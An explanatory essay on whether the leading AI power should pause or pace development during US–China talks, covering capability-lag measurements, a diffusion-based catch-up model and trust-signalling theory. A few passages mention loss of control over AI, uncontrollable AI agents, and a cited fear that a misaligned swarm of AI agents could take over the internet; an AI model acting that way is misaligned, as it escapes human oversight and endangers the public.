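# Whether the leading AI power should slow down while it negotiates

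## What the leader has to choose between

When countries that compete in a strategic technology negotiate limits on it, each side has to decide what to do with its own programme during the talks. If the leading side stops work, its rival carries on and narrows the gap. If it keeps working, the rival may conclude that the offer to negotiate is a stalling tactic. Naval powers faced this problem in 1921 and nuclear powers in 1958. The United States and China now face it with artificial intelligence (AI), because they are competing for the most capable systems and have also begun to talk about the risks.

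The leader here is the country with the most capable AI systems, and the follower is the country closest behind it. In late 2026 these are the United States and China, respectively. Companies do most of the work in both countries, so "the leader stops" means that its government gets its companies to stop, which is itself difficult. A country can also be ahead in other ways, such as in chips or the number of people who use AI, but these matter here mainly because they affect how capable its best systems are or soon will be.

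### Measuring a lead

People usually state a lead in AI as a single number of months, but that number can mean quite different things. Suppose a test scores AI systems in points, with no upper limit. The leader's best system scores 120 today and the follower's best scores 90. The leader has been improving by 5 points a month, so its best system scored 90 six months ago.

The capability gap is how much more the leader's best systems can do than the follower's at a given moment, which is 30 points in this example. The calendar lag is how long ago the leader was where the follower is now, which is six months. The catch-up time is how long the follower would need to draw level if the leader stopped today. It depends on how fast the follower moves from now on, so the figures given so far don't determine it. At 5 points a month, the leader's old speed, the follower needs six months, the same as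 the calendar lag. At 3 points a month, perhaps because it has fewer chips, it needs ten months. At 10 points a month, perhaps because it can copy solutions the leader had to find, it needs three.

Estimates of the American lead over China are mostly given as calendar lags. A government thinking about stopping needs to know the catch-up time, which is harder to know. The calendar lag can also mislead, because it can shrink while the gap in capability stays the same. Suppose both countries speed up from 5 to 10 points a month and stay 30 points apart. The calendar lag soon falls from six months to three.

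Stopping and slowing down need separate names too. A pause is a halt to work that makes the most advanced AI systems more capable; safety research and the use of existing systems may continue. Pacing means advancing more slowly than one could, without stopping. In the example, the time until the follower draws level is the 30-point gap divided by the difference between the two countries' speeds:

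| Follower's speed | Leader pauses | Leader paces itself at 2 points a month |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points a month | 10 months | 30 months |
| 5 points a month | 6 months | 10 months |
| 10 points a month | 3 months | just under 4 months |

If the follower is slow, the leader keeps its lead far longer by advancing even very slowly than by halting, but the choice makes little difference if the follower is fast.

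### What sets the follower's speed

One influence is compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run AI systems. The United States tries to hold China back in compute. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said on 20 November 2026 that the H200, the second-tier AI chip from the American company Nvidia, was still the most advanced one China could buy under licence. He also thought China's own chips were "probably many years behind", according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. That is the estimate of an official defending the policy, and a lag in chips is not the same as a lag in AI systems.

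Compute also limits what the leader loses by pausing. If it stops training better systems and the talks fail, it can resume with more data centres than the follower has. It would have lost some or all of its capability lead, but it would still have the means to rebuild one.

The follower's speed also depends on diffusion, meaning the part of its progress that comes from the leader's work, through publications, imitation, hiring, theft and distillation. In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model a large number of questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers, which can be much cheaper than discovering the same abilities independently. Diffusion makes the effect of a pause hard to predict. The follower can keep learning from the leader's existing work, but the leader is no longer producing anything new, so a follower that had relied heavily on imitation might slow down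 as it got close.

Recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build more capable successors, could change all of these calculations. Suppose that any country whose systems pass 110 points can use them to speed up its research to 20 points a month. A leader at 120 that keeps going then gains 20 points a month, while a follower at 90 that gains 5 falls further behind. If the leader pauses at 120 instead, the follower needs four months to reach 110 and half a month to gain the last 10 points, so it catches up in four and a half months rather than six. Self-improvement therefore increases what the leader gains by continuing. It also increases what the leader loses by pausing, even if the follower's research has not yet sped up.

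### The dilemma and its conditions

A leader that wants an agreement limiting AI development in both countries can mainly offer its own restraint, which is worth most to a rival that expects the leader to pull further ahead. If the leader stops before there is a deal, it gives up some of the lead that makes the rival want one. But continuing gives the rival reason to doubt the leader's intentions, because a government that only wanted to win would also be building at this stage.

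A larger lead may not always make a rival more willing to negotiate. A follower that is far behind might see a freeze as permanent second place and prefer to hold out until it has caught up. In that case the leader loses less by stopping than the dilemma implies, and a smaller gap might even help the talks. The dilemma depends on the follower fearing the leader's next advance more than it resents being held where it is.

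The leader faces a forced choice only while all of the following hold:

- **The talks last long compared with the catch-up time.** If the follower needs ten months to close a 30-point gap, a leader that pauses for one month of talks loses 3 points, which it can probably afford. If the talks take a year, the follower has drawn level two months before they end.
- **The follower does not stop too.** If both countries halt, the gap stays at 30 points for as long as both keep to it.
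- **Nothing between full speed and a halt is available or credible.** Pacing is the obvious middle course. But a government may lack the power to set its companies' speed, or it may slow them down without the rival being able to tell. A leader that drops from 5 points a month to 2 has paid for a signal, and if the other side cannot see the difference it gets little trust in return.

The leader has two common ways to get the follower to stop. An interim freeze is a halt that both sides keep while they negotiate a longer agreement. A conditional pause is one whose start, length or end depends on what the rival does. Both protect the leader only if it would notice cheating. The danger is a breakout, a secret or sudden resumption of forbidden development. The leader's protection then depends on the response window, which is the time a country has to respond to a rival's breakout before it becomes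 decisive. This window may be ample if the gap is large and progress is slow, but it may be too short to use if a few weeks of recursive self-improvement could settle the contest.

### Where the US–China talks stand

Strictly speaking, the United States is not yet in this position, because at the start of December 2026 it is not negotiating limits on AI development with China. The two governments have agreed to discuss risks and to warn each other of incidents.

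President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to hold a government dialogue on AI when they met in China in May, the state news agency Xinhua reported in *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Officials first held that dialogue about four months later, in September, as part of the eighth round of the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). In the four months before the talks began, a follower gaining 5 points a month on a leader that had paused would have closed two-thirds of the gap in the example.

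Xi then made a state visit to Washington, and on 25 and 26 September both governments announced what they had agreed. The White House published a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares it with the Chinese announcement. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" in which the two countries would discuss the dangers and advantages of SI. China's State Council announced a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and described its purpose in the same words as the White House, except that it wrote "AI" instead of "SI". "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, not only for systems that surpass humans. The White House said that both sides had agreed to use the term, but the Chinese government evidently went on writing "AI".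 The White House expected the next exchange "by November 2026", while the State Council expected it "in November 2026".

Both texts also provide for a communication channel for AI incidents, but the White House did not define an incident (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*), and it was unclear what each side would have to tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

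American officials have said explicitly that they want to limit the dialogue. Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science and technology office, wrote that it must not "drift toward global governance", as Stan reported. Trump said in September that he did not want new guardrails because they might make the United States lose its lead, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The same article reports that Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that the dialogue was meant to prevent misunderstandings and to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release and in keeping humans in command. ChinaTechNews.com's *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) noted no commitment to slow development.

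The agenda could grow. Bessent has mentioned protocols for uncontrollable AI agents and for the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026). These too would be rules for emergencies. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends regular contact between technical specialists and argues against a negotiation in which each side trades concessions. Such contact is probably easier to achieve, but it would not change the pace of development.

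It is unclear whether the exchange due in November took place. It had not yet happened on 17 November, when EconoTimes wrote about it. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen two days later, but neither the Chinese state agency's account of that meeting nor the Reuters report on Bessent's later remarks mentions a separate session. Bessent had said beforehand that the summit would advance the dialogue, so the two governments may count the leaders' conversation as the exchange.

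The most specific result from Shenzhen was an agreement between Trump and Xi, described by Treasury Secretary Bessent, that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne reported that in the same interview he also described it more narrowly, as a rule that "no major military operation" should begin without a human being involved, which would cover far fewer decisions. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention a military agreement. It reports that Xi called for coordination against AI's security risks and for keeping AI under human control. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports an agreement to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety but does not say what they are, and the phrase appears in neither the Reuters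 report nor the Chinese one.

None of these agreements limits how capable either country may make its AI systems, how fast it may develop them or how much compute it may use. The competition continued around the summit. On 16 November, three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department took steps to tighten China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. After the meeting, Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. He saw no conflict between this and the military agreement. According to AsiaOne, Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

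### The main answers

If talks about limits begin, the leader could pause first, giving up some of its lead in the hope that a visible sacrifice persuades the rival to follow, as the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed. It could slow down without stopping, a course associated with Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, and count on the rival being able to see that it has slowed. It could build the largest lead it can before it bargains. This is the natural choice for anyone who agrees with Bessent that "nothing else would matter" if China won the race, a remark reported in *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting* (Gonzalez, 2026). Or it could stop only if the rival does, which protects the lead as long as each side can check that the other has stopped.

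## How fast a follower catches a leader that stops

Published estimates of the American lead over China in 2026 run from about three months to about eight. Nearly all are calendar lags, which measure how long after the leader the follower reaches the same capability. Nobody can observe how long the follower would take to catch a stopped leader while the leader keeps moving, so analysts infer this catch-up time from the lag and a theory of where the follower's progress comes from. The theory matters at least as much as the lag. For a follower six months behind, different assumptions give catch-up times from about four months to a year or more.

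### How long the lead is

The best-documented measurement of the gap comes from the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026). In April 2026, CAISI tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, and put it about eight months behind the American frontier.

CAISI adapted its method from educational testing, treating each AI model as a student and each task as an exam question. The chance that a model solves a task depends only on the difference between the model's ability, θ, and the task's difficulty, d: p = 1/(1 + e^(d − θ)). CAISI estimated these abilities and difficulties from the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks, in cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. DeepSeek V4's estimated ability was close to that of GPT-5, which OpenAI had released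 about eight months earlier.

The same data give a rough estimate of the capability gap. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, on a scale where every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5's odds were therefore about 12 times as high. On a task that DeepSeek V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed more than nine times in ten.

On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, V4 looked about as good as American models only two months old. CAISI chose its tests in advance and included some with unpublished questions, which account for most of the difference between its results and DeepSeek's. V4 scored 46% on a private set of abstract puzzles, against 79% for GPT-5.5, and 44% against 78% on a private programming test. On published math and science questions, the two were nearly level. A developer can tune a model to public tests, deliberately or not,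 so the private ones deserve more weight. DeepSeek's technical paper acknowledged a larger gap than its benchmarks suggest. It put V4 three to six months behind, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, which gives about seven months as a common estimate of the American lead and suggests the gap may be widening. Kyle Chan, testifying to a congressional committee in April 2026, described the gap as "several months or more".

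Later measurements mostly compare open-weight models with closed ones. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone can run the models. The strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so the comparison is a rough proxy for the gap between Chinese and American models. On 3 December 2026 the best of them, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the closed frontier, according to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). The proxy is imperfect because some open-weight models are American, such as Amazon's Ergo, which was 177 days behind.

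The lag also varies by ability. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found open models about 4.4 months behind in the length of the tasks they can complete. Barry's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from China's Z.ai, was 6–7 months behind in cybersecurity.

Trends in the lag are even less reliable. In June, in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, Dborin (2026) extended the trend on one popular index and projected that the gap would reach zero on the date in the title. Dborin did not believe this projection, because the average lag over 18 benchmarks had stayed flat at just under five months. On that date, the lag by Raschka's measure was 93 days. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) warn against using one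 fixed set of benchmarks over the years, because each benchmark is specific to the period in which it was made. Once every good model scores close to full marks on a test, the follower appears to have caught up whether or not it has.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei fears that a misaligned swarm of AI agents could take over the internet within 6–12 months. That figure is not an estimate of the American lead. In May 2026, gentic.news reported that Amodei expected a Chinese equivalent of Mythos, an advanced Anthropic model, within 12 months. That forecast concerns one model and assumes that American companies do not stop.

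All these measurements, including CAISI's, leave out models that companies have built but not released. A company can use a model internally for months before selling access to it, or never sell it. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) mentions a release that OpenAI cancelled. Chinese companies can hold models back as well, so the measured lag is wrong only by the difference between the two delays. If American companies wait three months before a release and Chinese companies wait one, a measured lag of eight months means a true lag of ten. The true lag is probably somewhat longer than the measured one, though no published figure shows by how much.

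### From lag to catch-up time

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* put the raw American lead at 4–8 months, but estimated that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. It explained that much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using algorithms that Americans discovered, and a halted United States would stop supplying new ones.

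Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, turned this idea into equations in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026). The model uses a capability scale on which 0 means AI systems can automate machine-learning engineering and 1 means they surpass human scientists in every field. The leader starts at 0 and the follower, six months behind, starts at −0.0585, so the capability gap G is 0.0585.

The follower advances in two ways. Its own research moves it forward by an amount a each month, and diffusion closes a fixed fraction δ of the remaining gap each month:

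follower's speed = a + δG

If the leader halts, the gap shrinks at exactly this speed. To find out when it reaches zero, add the constant a/δ to the gap. The follower's speed is δ times this sum, so the sum shrinks by the same proportion every month, in the way a radioactive substance decays. After t months it has fallen from G + a/δ to (G + a/δ)e^(−δt). The follower draws level when only the constant a/δ is left, and solving for t gives the catch-up time T:

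T = (1/δ) ln(1 + δG/a)

Gan's fitted values are δ = 0.106 and, at the start, a ≈ 0.0014 a month. With a starting gap G of 0.0585, diffusion initially adds 0.106 × 0.0585 ≈ 0.0062 a month, which is 81% of the follower's progress at that point. The ratio δG/a is about 4.4, so the follower catches the stopped leader in about ln(1 + 4.4)/0.106 ≈ 16 months.

The follower closes the first half of the gap in about five months, while there is still a lot to copy, and needs another 11 months for the second half. By the time it catches up, it is relying only on its own research and advancing at less than a fifth of its initial speed.

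The 16-month estimate leaves out any speedup in the follower's own research, which Gan's full model includes. In that model, computing power doubles every six months and so quadruples every year, but quadrupling it only doubles the pace of research. The follower's improving models also make its researchers slightly more productive. After 12 months, its own research runs at about 2.3 times the initial rate. This speedup comes as diffusion is fading, so it shortens the slow final stretch. The catch-up time falls to 12 months, still twice the six-month lag.

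Under Gan's Proposition 1, a leader that halts stays ahead longer the more the follower depends on copying. If the follower had been keeping pace until the halt, it catches up in (1 + u) ln(1 + u)/u times the lag, where u is the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research when the leader halts. With no diffusion the factor is 1, as in the introductory example of a follower that moves at the leader's old speed. The factor reaches 2 when diffusion supplies about 80% of the follower's progress and 3 when it supplies 94%.

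The result changes a great deal if the follower can do more for itself. Gan recalculated the catch-up time for followers that are all six months behind at the start but rely less on diffusion:

| Share of initial progress from diffusion | Own research pace, as a fraction of the leader's full speed at equal capability | Catch-up time |
|---|---|---|
| 81% | 0.13 | 12.0 months |
| 61% | 0.27 | 9.1 months |
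| 41% | 0.42 | 7.6 months |
| None | 0.71 | 6.0 months |
| None, with compute equal to the leader's | 1.00 | 4.4 months |

The last follower needs less than its six-month lag because it has more compute than the leader had when it covered the same ground.

Under Proposition 2 of the model, the follower never overtakes the leader as long as the leader's speed is at least a, the speed of the follower's own research. If the leader holds a steady speed v, the gap settles at (v − a)/δ. With Gan's values and constant research, a leader that slows to 0.0035 a month, a bit over a quarter of its initial full speed, ends up with a third of its original gap. If it then stopped, the follower would catch it in about eight and a half months instead of 16.

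In the full model, the leader could stay ahead using only 0.86% of its compute for capability research, compared with 50% at full speed. At 0.5%, the follower would overtake it after about 20 months. But if the leader keeps its research at the minimum, the time the follower would need to catch up after a stop shrinks almost to nothing.

### How much of this Gan measured

The six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time are judgments from the AI Futures Project, and Gan chose δ and a so that the model would reproduce them. The 81% follows from that fit. The growth of compute and its effect on research are also assumptions. Gan describes the numbers as a scenario, not as estimates of what any country can do.

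The model therefore cannot confirm that a paused United States would have a year before the follower catches up. It can show what would have to be true for the AI Futures Project to be right, and some of that can be checked. For the follower to need 12 months, its own research would have to run at only 0.13 times the leader's pace. Gan calculates that a follower with 1.7% of the leader's compute would work at that pace.

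China appears to have much more compute than the follower in Gan's scenario. Parrack, writing for the research organisation Forethought, estimates that the United States has about nine times China's AI compute, and that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much as a Chinese counterpart. Parrack estimates that, at equal capability, the American laboratory's advantage would make its research about 1.9 times as fast. Gan's rule gives the same result, since the square root of 3.5 is about 1.9. A Chinese laboratory would then do research at a little over half the American pace, four times the follower's rate in Gan's scenario.

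With that ratio and the same six-month lag, Gan's equation gives a catch-up time of just under seven months, and diffusion would supply only about a quarter of the follower's progress. The national ratio of nine to one gives eight to nine months and a diffusion share of about half. The minimum effort needed to stay ahead changes even more. Against a laboratory with 1/3.5 as much compute, the leader would have to keep about 14% of its compute on capability research, not 0.86%.

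These figures are also rough, because they assume that Chinese laboratories get as much research out of each chip as American ones do and devote a similar share of their compute to research. If Chinese laboratories are less efficient, catching up would take closer to a year. But it would take a full year only if their own research were far weaker than the compute figures suggest, so a government planning a pause would be safer to count on seven to nine months until there is better evidence.

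A follower that catches up with the leader can still lose. In Gan's calculation, the leader waits for 36 months while the follower keeps advancing. The follower passes the leader's frozen position, but the leader still reaches the top of the scale first, at month 39.6, because it resumes with three years of accumulated compute and the follower has nobody to copy once it is in front. The result also depends on the follower's research being weak, since a stronger follower would make more progress in the same three years.

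In Gan's scenario, the probability of a catastrophe, meaning a catastrophic failure or a loss of control over AI, is 80% if both countries race. It drops to 29% if the leader pauses alone for 12 months and spends the time on safety research. This drop depends on the assumption that the first country to reach the top of the scale can also end the danger from the other country's AI, for example through some defensive intervention. If each country's programme remains dangerous until it reaches the top itself, a unilateral pause lowers the probability only from 99% to 94%, because it does not make the follower more careful.

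The timing of the pause also matters. In Gan's main scenario, getting from 0 to 1 takes 18 months at full speed, and the best time to pause is at the start. If it takes 36 months, the leader does best to wait until about month 15, and even then a 49% chance of catastrophe remains. The starting risk is again the AI Futures Project's judgment, so these percentages are a better guide to the direction of each effect than to its size.

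### Whether slowing the United States slows China

Some advocates of a slowdown say that the follower's dependence on the leader removes most of the disadvantage of slowing down first. In a July 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project called a lot of Chinese AI progress "parasitic" on American progress. He said that slowing the United States might be the most effective way to slow China, but that he had not worked the idea out in detail. *America First*, an essay that appeared a few days later, went further, arguing that if Chinese progress follows American progress, the United States could slow AI everywhere by slowing its own companies, without a treaty.

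In Gan's equation, with a diffusion share of 81%, the follower advances 0.0585 in the year after the leader halts. Solving the equation for a leader that continues at full speed gives the follower an advance of roughly 0.165 over the same year, nearly three times as much. So a halt in the United States could slow China drastically, but China would still catch up, because even a slow follower gains on a leader that has stopped. With no diffusion, the halt would not slow the follower.

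Kokotajlo named three ways American work reaches China. The first is open imitation. Anthropic invested heavily in coding agents, everyone could see that it was working, and companies elsewhere did the same. The second is the leaking and theft of secrets. Kokotajlo had no direct evidence of this, but said he would assume that Chinese intelligence services had deeply penetrated all the American AI companies. The third is distillation, about which American companies have made specific accusations. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* summarises a May 2026 paper in which Anthropic accused Chinese laboratories of using thousands of fake accounts to collect the outputs of American models. Anthropic is well placed to know because it can see suspicious accounts on its own service, but it also competes with these laboratories and lobbies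 for tighter export controls. The number of fake accounts also doesn't show how much the collected outputs improved anyone's model.

The size of the lead is indirect evidence that the follower depends on the leader. In Gan's model, a follower with no diffusion from the leader would need about half the leader's compute to keep pace from six months behind. Parrack estimates that China has a ninth of the leader's compute. Something other than compute must make up the difference, and copying is the obvious candidate.

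Chinese laboratories may also be keeping up because they are more efficient. *America First* grants that they pioneered several techniques now central to the design of American models, and that they work with fewer resources and less compute. CAISI's tests offer some support. DeepSeek V4 cost less to run than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on five of seven benchmarks. Training on another model's answers can make a model more capable but does not by itself make it cheap to run, so at least part of DeepSeek's skill is probably its own. A laboratory with such skill would keep advancing after its American rivals stopped.

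A pause also leaves the follower with everything it has already learned. Chinese engineers will still know that coding agents work after Anthropic stops improving them, and they can still train on data already collected from American models. Because a pause as defined here lets companies keep selling their existing models, distillation can continue until the follower has learned all it can from them. Gan's equation represents this as diffusion that continues until the gap is closed.

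Nobody has measured the share of Chinese progress that depends on American work. *America First* says its case rests mostly on "a few interesting tweets" and calls for a regular estimate of how much of each foreign release derives from American models. The evidence also comes from a few connected sources. The AI Futures Project supplied the one-year judgment, Gan's model takes it as an input, and Kokotajlo belongs to the project, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. Chinese progress very likely depends considerably on American progress, but the compute figures suggest the share is closer to a quarter or a half than to four-fifths.

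### What could lengthen the catch-up time

A leader that wants a longer pause can weaken the follower's own research or reduce diffusion. Gan's Proposition 5 gives the effect of small changes to each. Cutting the follower's own research by 10% adds about a tenth of the lag to the catch-up time, while cutting diffusion by 10% adds about a tenth of the difference between the catch-up time and the lag. With a 12-month catch-up time and a six-month lag, either cut adds about 0.6 months.

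If the true catch-up time is closer to eight months, cutting the follower's own research by 10% still adds 0.6 months, but cutting diffusion by 10% adds only 0.2. Secrecy slows a follower less when it copies less, so whether to focus on chips or secrets also depends on how much of the follower's progress comes from diffusion, which has not been measured.

**Export controls** restrict the compute available for the follower's own research. Anthropic's *2028* partly credits them for a substantial lead in compute. The Decoder reports the paper's forecast that the total computing capacity of Huawei, the Chinese chip designer, would equal 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. If China had to rely on Huawei's chips alone, its compute would be much closer to the level that Gan's 12 months require. But according to the same paper, Chinese laboratories also use smuggled chips and rent American ones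 in data centres abroad, which helps to explain why Parrack's ratio is only nine to one. Chan told Congress that a lack of compute holds Chinese laboratories back, and named limited capital as another cause, alongside the export controls.

However, the controls have not produced a long lead in capability. Anthropic itself describes Chinese models as "not far behind". In Gan's calculations, halving the growth of the follower's research capacity lengthens the catch-up time by only 1.3 months. This works slowly because the follower keeps the chips it already has, and most of the benefit would come after the first year. Immediately cutting the follower's research speed by a quarter adds 1.5 months, but under Gan's rule that requires taking away about 44% of its research compute. ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* criticizes the case for the controls for assuming that the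 contest will be decided within about two years. If it lasts longer, a few months of delay are worth less.

**Withholding models** is a way to slow diffusion. A Chinese company cannot distil a model that it cannot query, so American companies could keep improving their systems internally and release them later or not at all. *America First* describes a scenario with slower public releases and a preserved lead. Withholding would have to begin well before a pause, because the follower can already query the models on sale. It would also cost the companies revenue and leave customers with weaker products. Its effect on Chinese progress is still a guess, because it blocks distillation but does not stop Chinese companies from hiring staff, reading publications or stealing, and nobody has published how much each contributes. Gan finds that halving all forms of diffusion would add 2.9 months, more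 than either of the cuts to the follower's own research.

**Tighter security** also slows diffusion, but Gan's equation probably understates how much security matters. In the equation, diffusion closes about a tenth of the gap each month, but a follower that steals the weights of the leader's best system, and has the chips to run it, catches up that day. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" as long as a state can steal the weights, and the AI Futures Project thinks American companies are far from being able to stop a state from doing so.

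Both therefore argue that a slower pace could lengthen the lead. A country that races ahead with poor security may lose each new system to theft soon after building it. If it slows down and uses the time to secure its laboratories, there is less to steal in the meantime and it can keep more of what it builds afterwards. The strength of this argument depends on whether the security work gets done. Parrack, citing a 2024 study by the research organisation RAND, says the companies are not on track to protect themselves against a state and would probably need outside help.

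## Why advancing during talks makes a rival distrust them

A leader that keeps building during talks can ruin a deal even if the follower believes it is sincere today, because the follower may expect it to demand more once it is stronger. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. James Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), showed that two states can fail to settle even when a settlement would leave both better off than fighting, because a state whose power is growing cannot bind itself to keep the terms later. Robert Powell, in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), traced the problem to large, rapid shifts in power. Suppose the AI leader is 30 points ahead when talks open and 60 points ahead a year later. By then it may see equal ceilings on compute, which it would have accepted at the start, as a bad deal, and no court can hold it to its earlier offer. A follower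 that foresees this has less reason to make concessions. But if only the leader pauses, the follower becomes the one growing stronger, and it may reopen the terms when it catches up.

### What a concession tells the follower

The follower also has to judge whether the leader wants limits at all. Any government can say it does, so saying so is weak evidence. An action is stronger evidence if a leader bent on dominance would be unwilling to do it. Political scientists call such actions costly signals. Andrew Kydd's *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) builds a theory of reassurance on them. Its central result is that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for the sake of cooperation.

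Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose the follower thinks there is a 40% chance that the leader is sincere, meaning that it prefers mutual limits to winning, and a 60% chance that it seeks dominance. Now the leader pauses for three months and admits inspectors. The follower believes that 70% of sincere leaders would do this, but only 10% of dominance-seeking ones. Out of 100 possible leaders, 28 sincere ones and 6 dominance-seeking ones would then make the concession, so the follower should raise its belief to 28/34, or 82%. The same calculation for two other concessions gives:

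| Concession | Sincere leaders who would make it | Dominance-seeking leaders who would make it | Belief if the leader makes it | Belief if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another round of talks | 95% | 90% | 41% | 25% |
| Three-month pause with inspectors | 70% | 10% | 82% | 18% |
| One-year pause without conditions | 5% | 0.1% | 97% | 39% |

Agreeing to more talks does almost nothing to change a rival's view of the leader, because sincere and insincere leaders would both agree. A one-year pause would be nearly conclusive evidence of sincerity, but even sincere leaders hardly ever offer one. If the rival needs seven to nine months to catch up, a leader that pauses for a year gives up its whole lead to a rival that may not pause in return.

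The last column shows how much trust the leader loses by continuing. If it refuses the three-month pause, the follower's belief that it is sincere falls from 40% to 18%, while refusing the one-year pause lowers that belief by only one percentage point. Advancing during talks therefore looks suspicious mainly when the follower thinks a sincere leader could have stopped safely. A leader that can explain convincingly why stopping would be dangerous loses less trust by continuing.

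### Why the two kinds of leader behave differently

Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, illustrate Kydd's model with these payoffs:

| Outcome for a state | If it is sincere | If it seeks dominance |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides show restraint | 2 | 1 |
| It builds while the other side shows restraint | 1 | 2 |
| Both sides build | 0 | 0 |
| It shows restraint while the other side builds | −1 | −1 |

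Both kinds of state lose the same amount if a rival exploits their restraint, but they gain different amounts from exploiting a rival's restraint. Let t be the probability that the other side is sincere and will show restraint. A sincere state expects a payoff of 2t − (1 − t) = 3t − 1 from restraint and t from building, so restraint is better only if t is above one half. In the example, a sincere follower would reject a deal after another round of talks, when t is 41%, and accept one after the three-month pause, when t is 82%.

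Kydd's states play this game twice. The stakes in the first round are α times those in the second, so a small α represents a minor concession before the main agreement. Each state watches what the other does in the first round and then decides whether to trust it with the larger stakes. With trust below one half, the payoffs set two limits on α:

- **The concession must be large enough to deter a fake.** First-round restraint costs a dominance-seeking state α. In return it gets a chance t of meeting a sincere partner and exploiting it in the second round, which is worth 2. Faking does not pay if α is greater than 2t.
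- **It must be small enough for a sincere state to risk.** Restraint costs a sincere state α(1 − 2t) in the first round and brings an expected 2t from cooperation in the second. The risk is worth taking if α is less than 2t/(1 − 2t).

When t is 40%, any α between 0.8 and 4 works, but when t is 10%, α has to lie between 0.2 and 0.25. Kydd concludes that a suitable concession exists however little the two sides trust each other. But when trust is low, the range is so narrow that a government that cannot measure its rival's trust could easily miss it.

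Yoder and Haynes tested the model on 321 people, nearly all of them undergraduates, who played for about a dollar a game. Larger concessions were better evidence of sincerity. Sincere players made fewer than 60% of the cooperative moves when first-round stakes were lowest and nearly 85% when they were highest. Two sincere players cooperated most often in the second round when the first-round stakes were intermediate, as Kydd's theory predicts. But even at those stakes, sincere pairs failed to cooperate 60–80% of the time when players began with only a one-in-three chance of meeting a sincere partner. Students playing for a dollar are a poor stand-in for governments, but Yoder and Haynes chose conditions that favoured the theory, and cooperation still fell well short of its predictions.

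The effect also depends on who receives the signal. *Price of Peace* (2020) reports two survey experiments with Americans on the 2015 Iran nuclear deal. The people who least needed reassurance changed their minds most, so costly signals polarised opinion. If officials in Beijing react the same way, an American pause would mainly persuade those who already favoured a deal.

Public statements may reassure a rival more than Kydd's account implies. *Costly Concealment* (Yoder and Spaniel, 2022) presents a model in which a state can reassure others simply by keeping up a cooperative public story, because a hostile state would have to hide what it was really doing, and hiding it is a burden. The American government does not keep up such a story. On 13 September 2026, less than two weeks before Xi's visit to Washington, Trump said that "whoever wins AI, wins".

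### Osgood's small steps

*An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), by the psychologist Charles Osgood, proposes a way to build trust between rivals who have little of it. One side announces a small concession, carries it out on schedule whatever the rival does, and invites the rival to respond in whatever way it chooses. It keeps taking small steps for a while even if the rival doesn't respond, takes larger ones if the rival reciprocates, and never gives up its ability to defend itself.

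Repeated steps are meant to make up for the weakness of each signal. If sincere leaders take each step 80% of the time and dominance-seeking ones 40%, every completed step doubles the odds that the leader is sincere. A follower that initially sees a 10% chance of sincerity would raise it to 47% after three steps and 64% after four. But this calculation overstates how well repetition works, because it treats the steps as independent. A leader that is faking has good reason to take all the small steps and cheat when the stakes are high.

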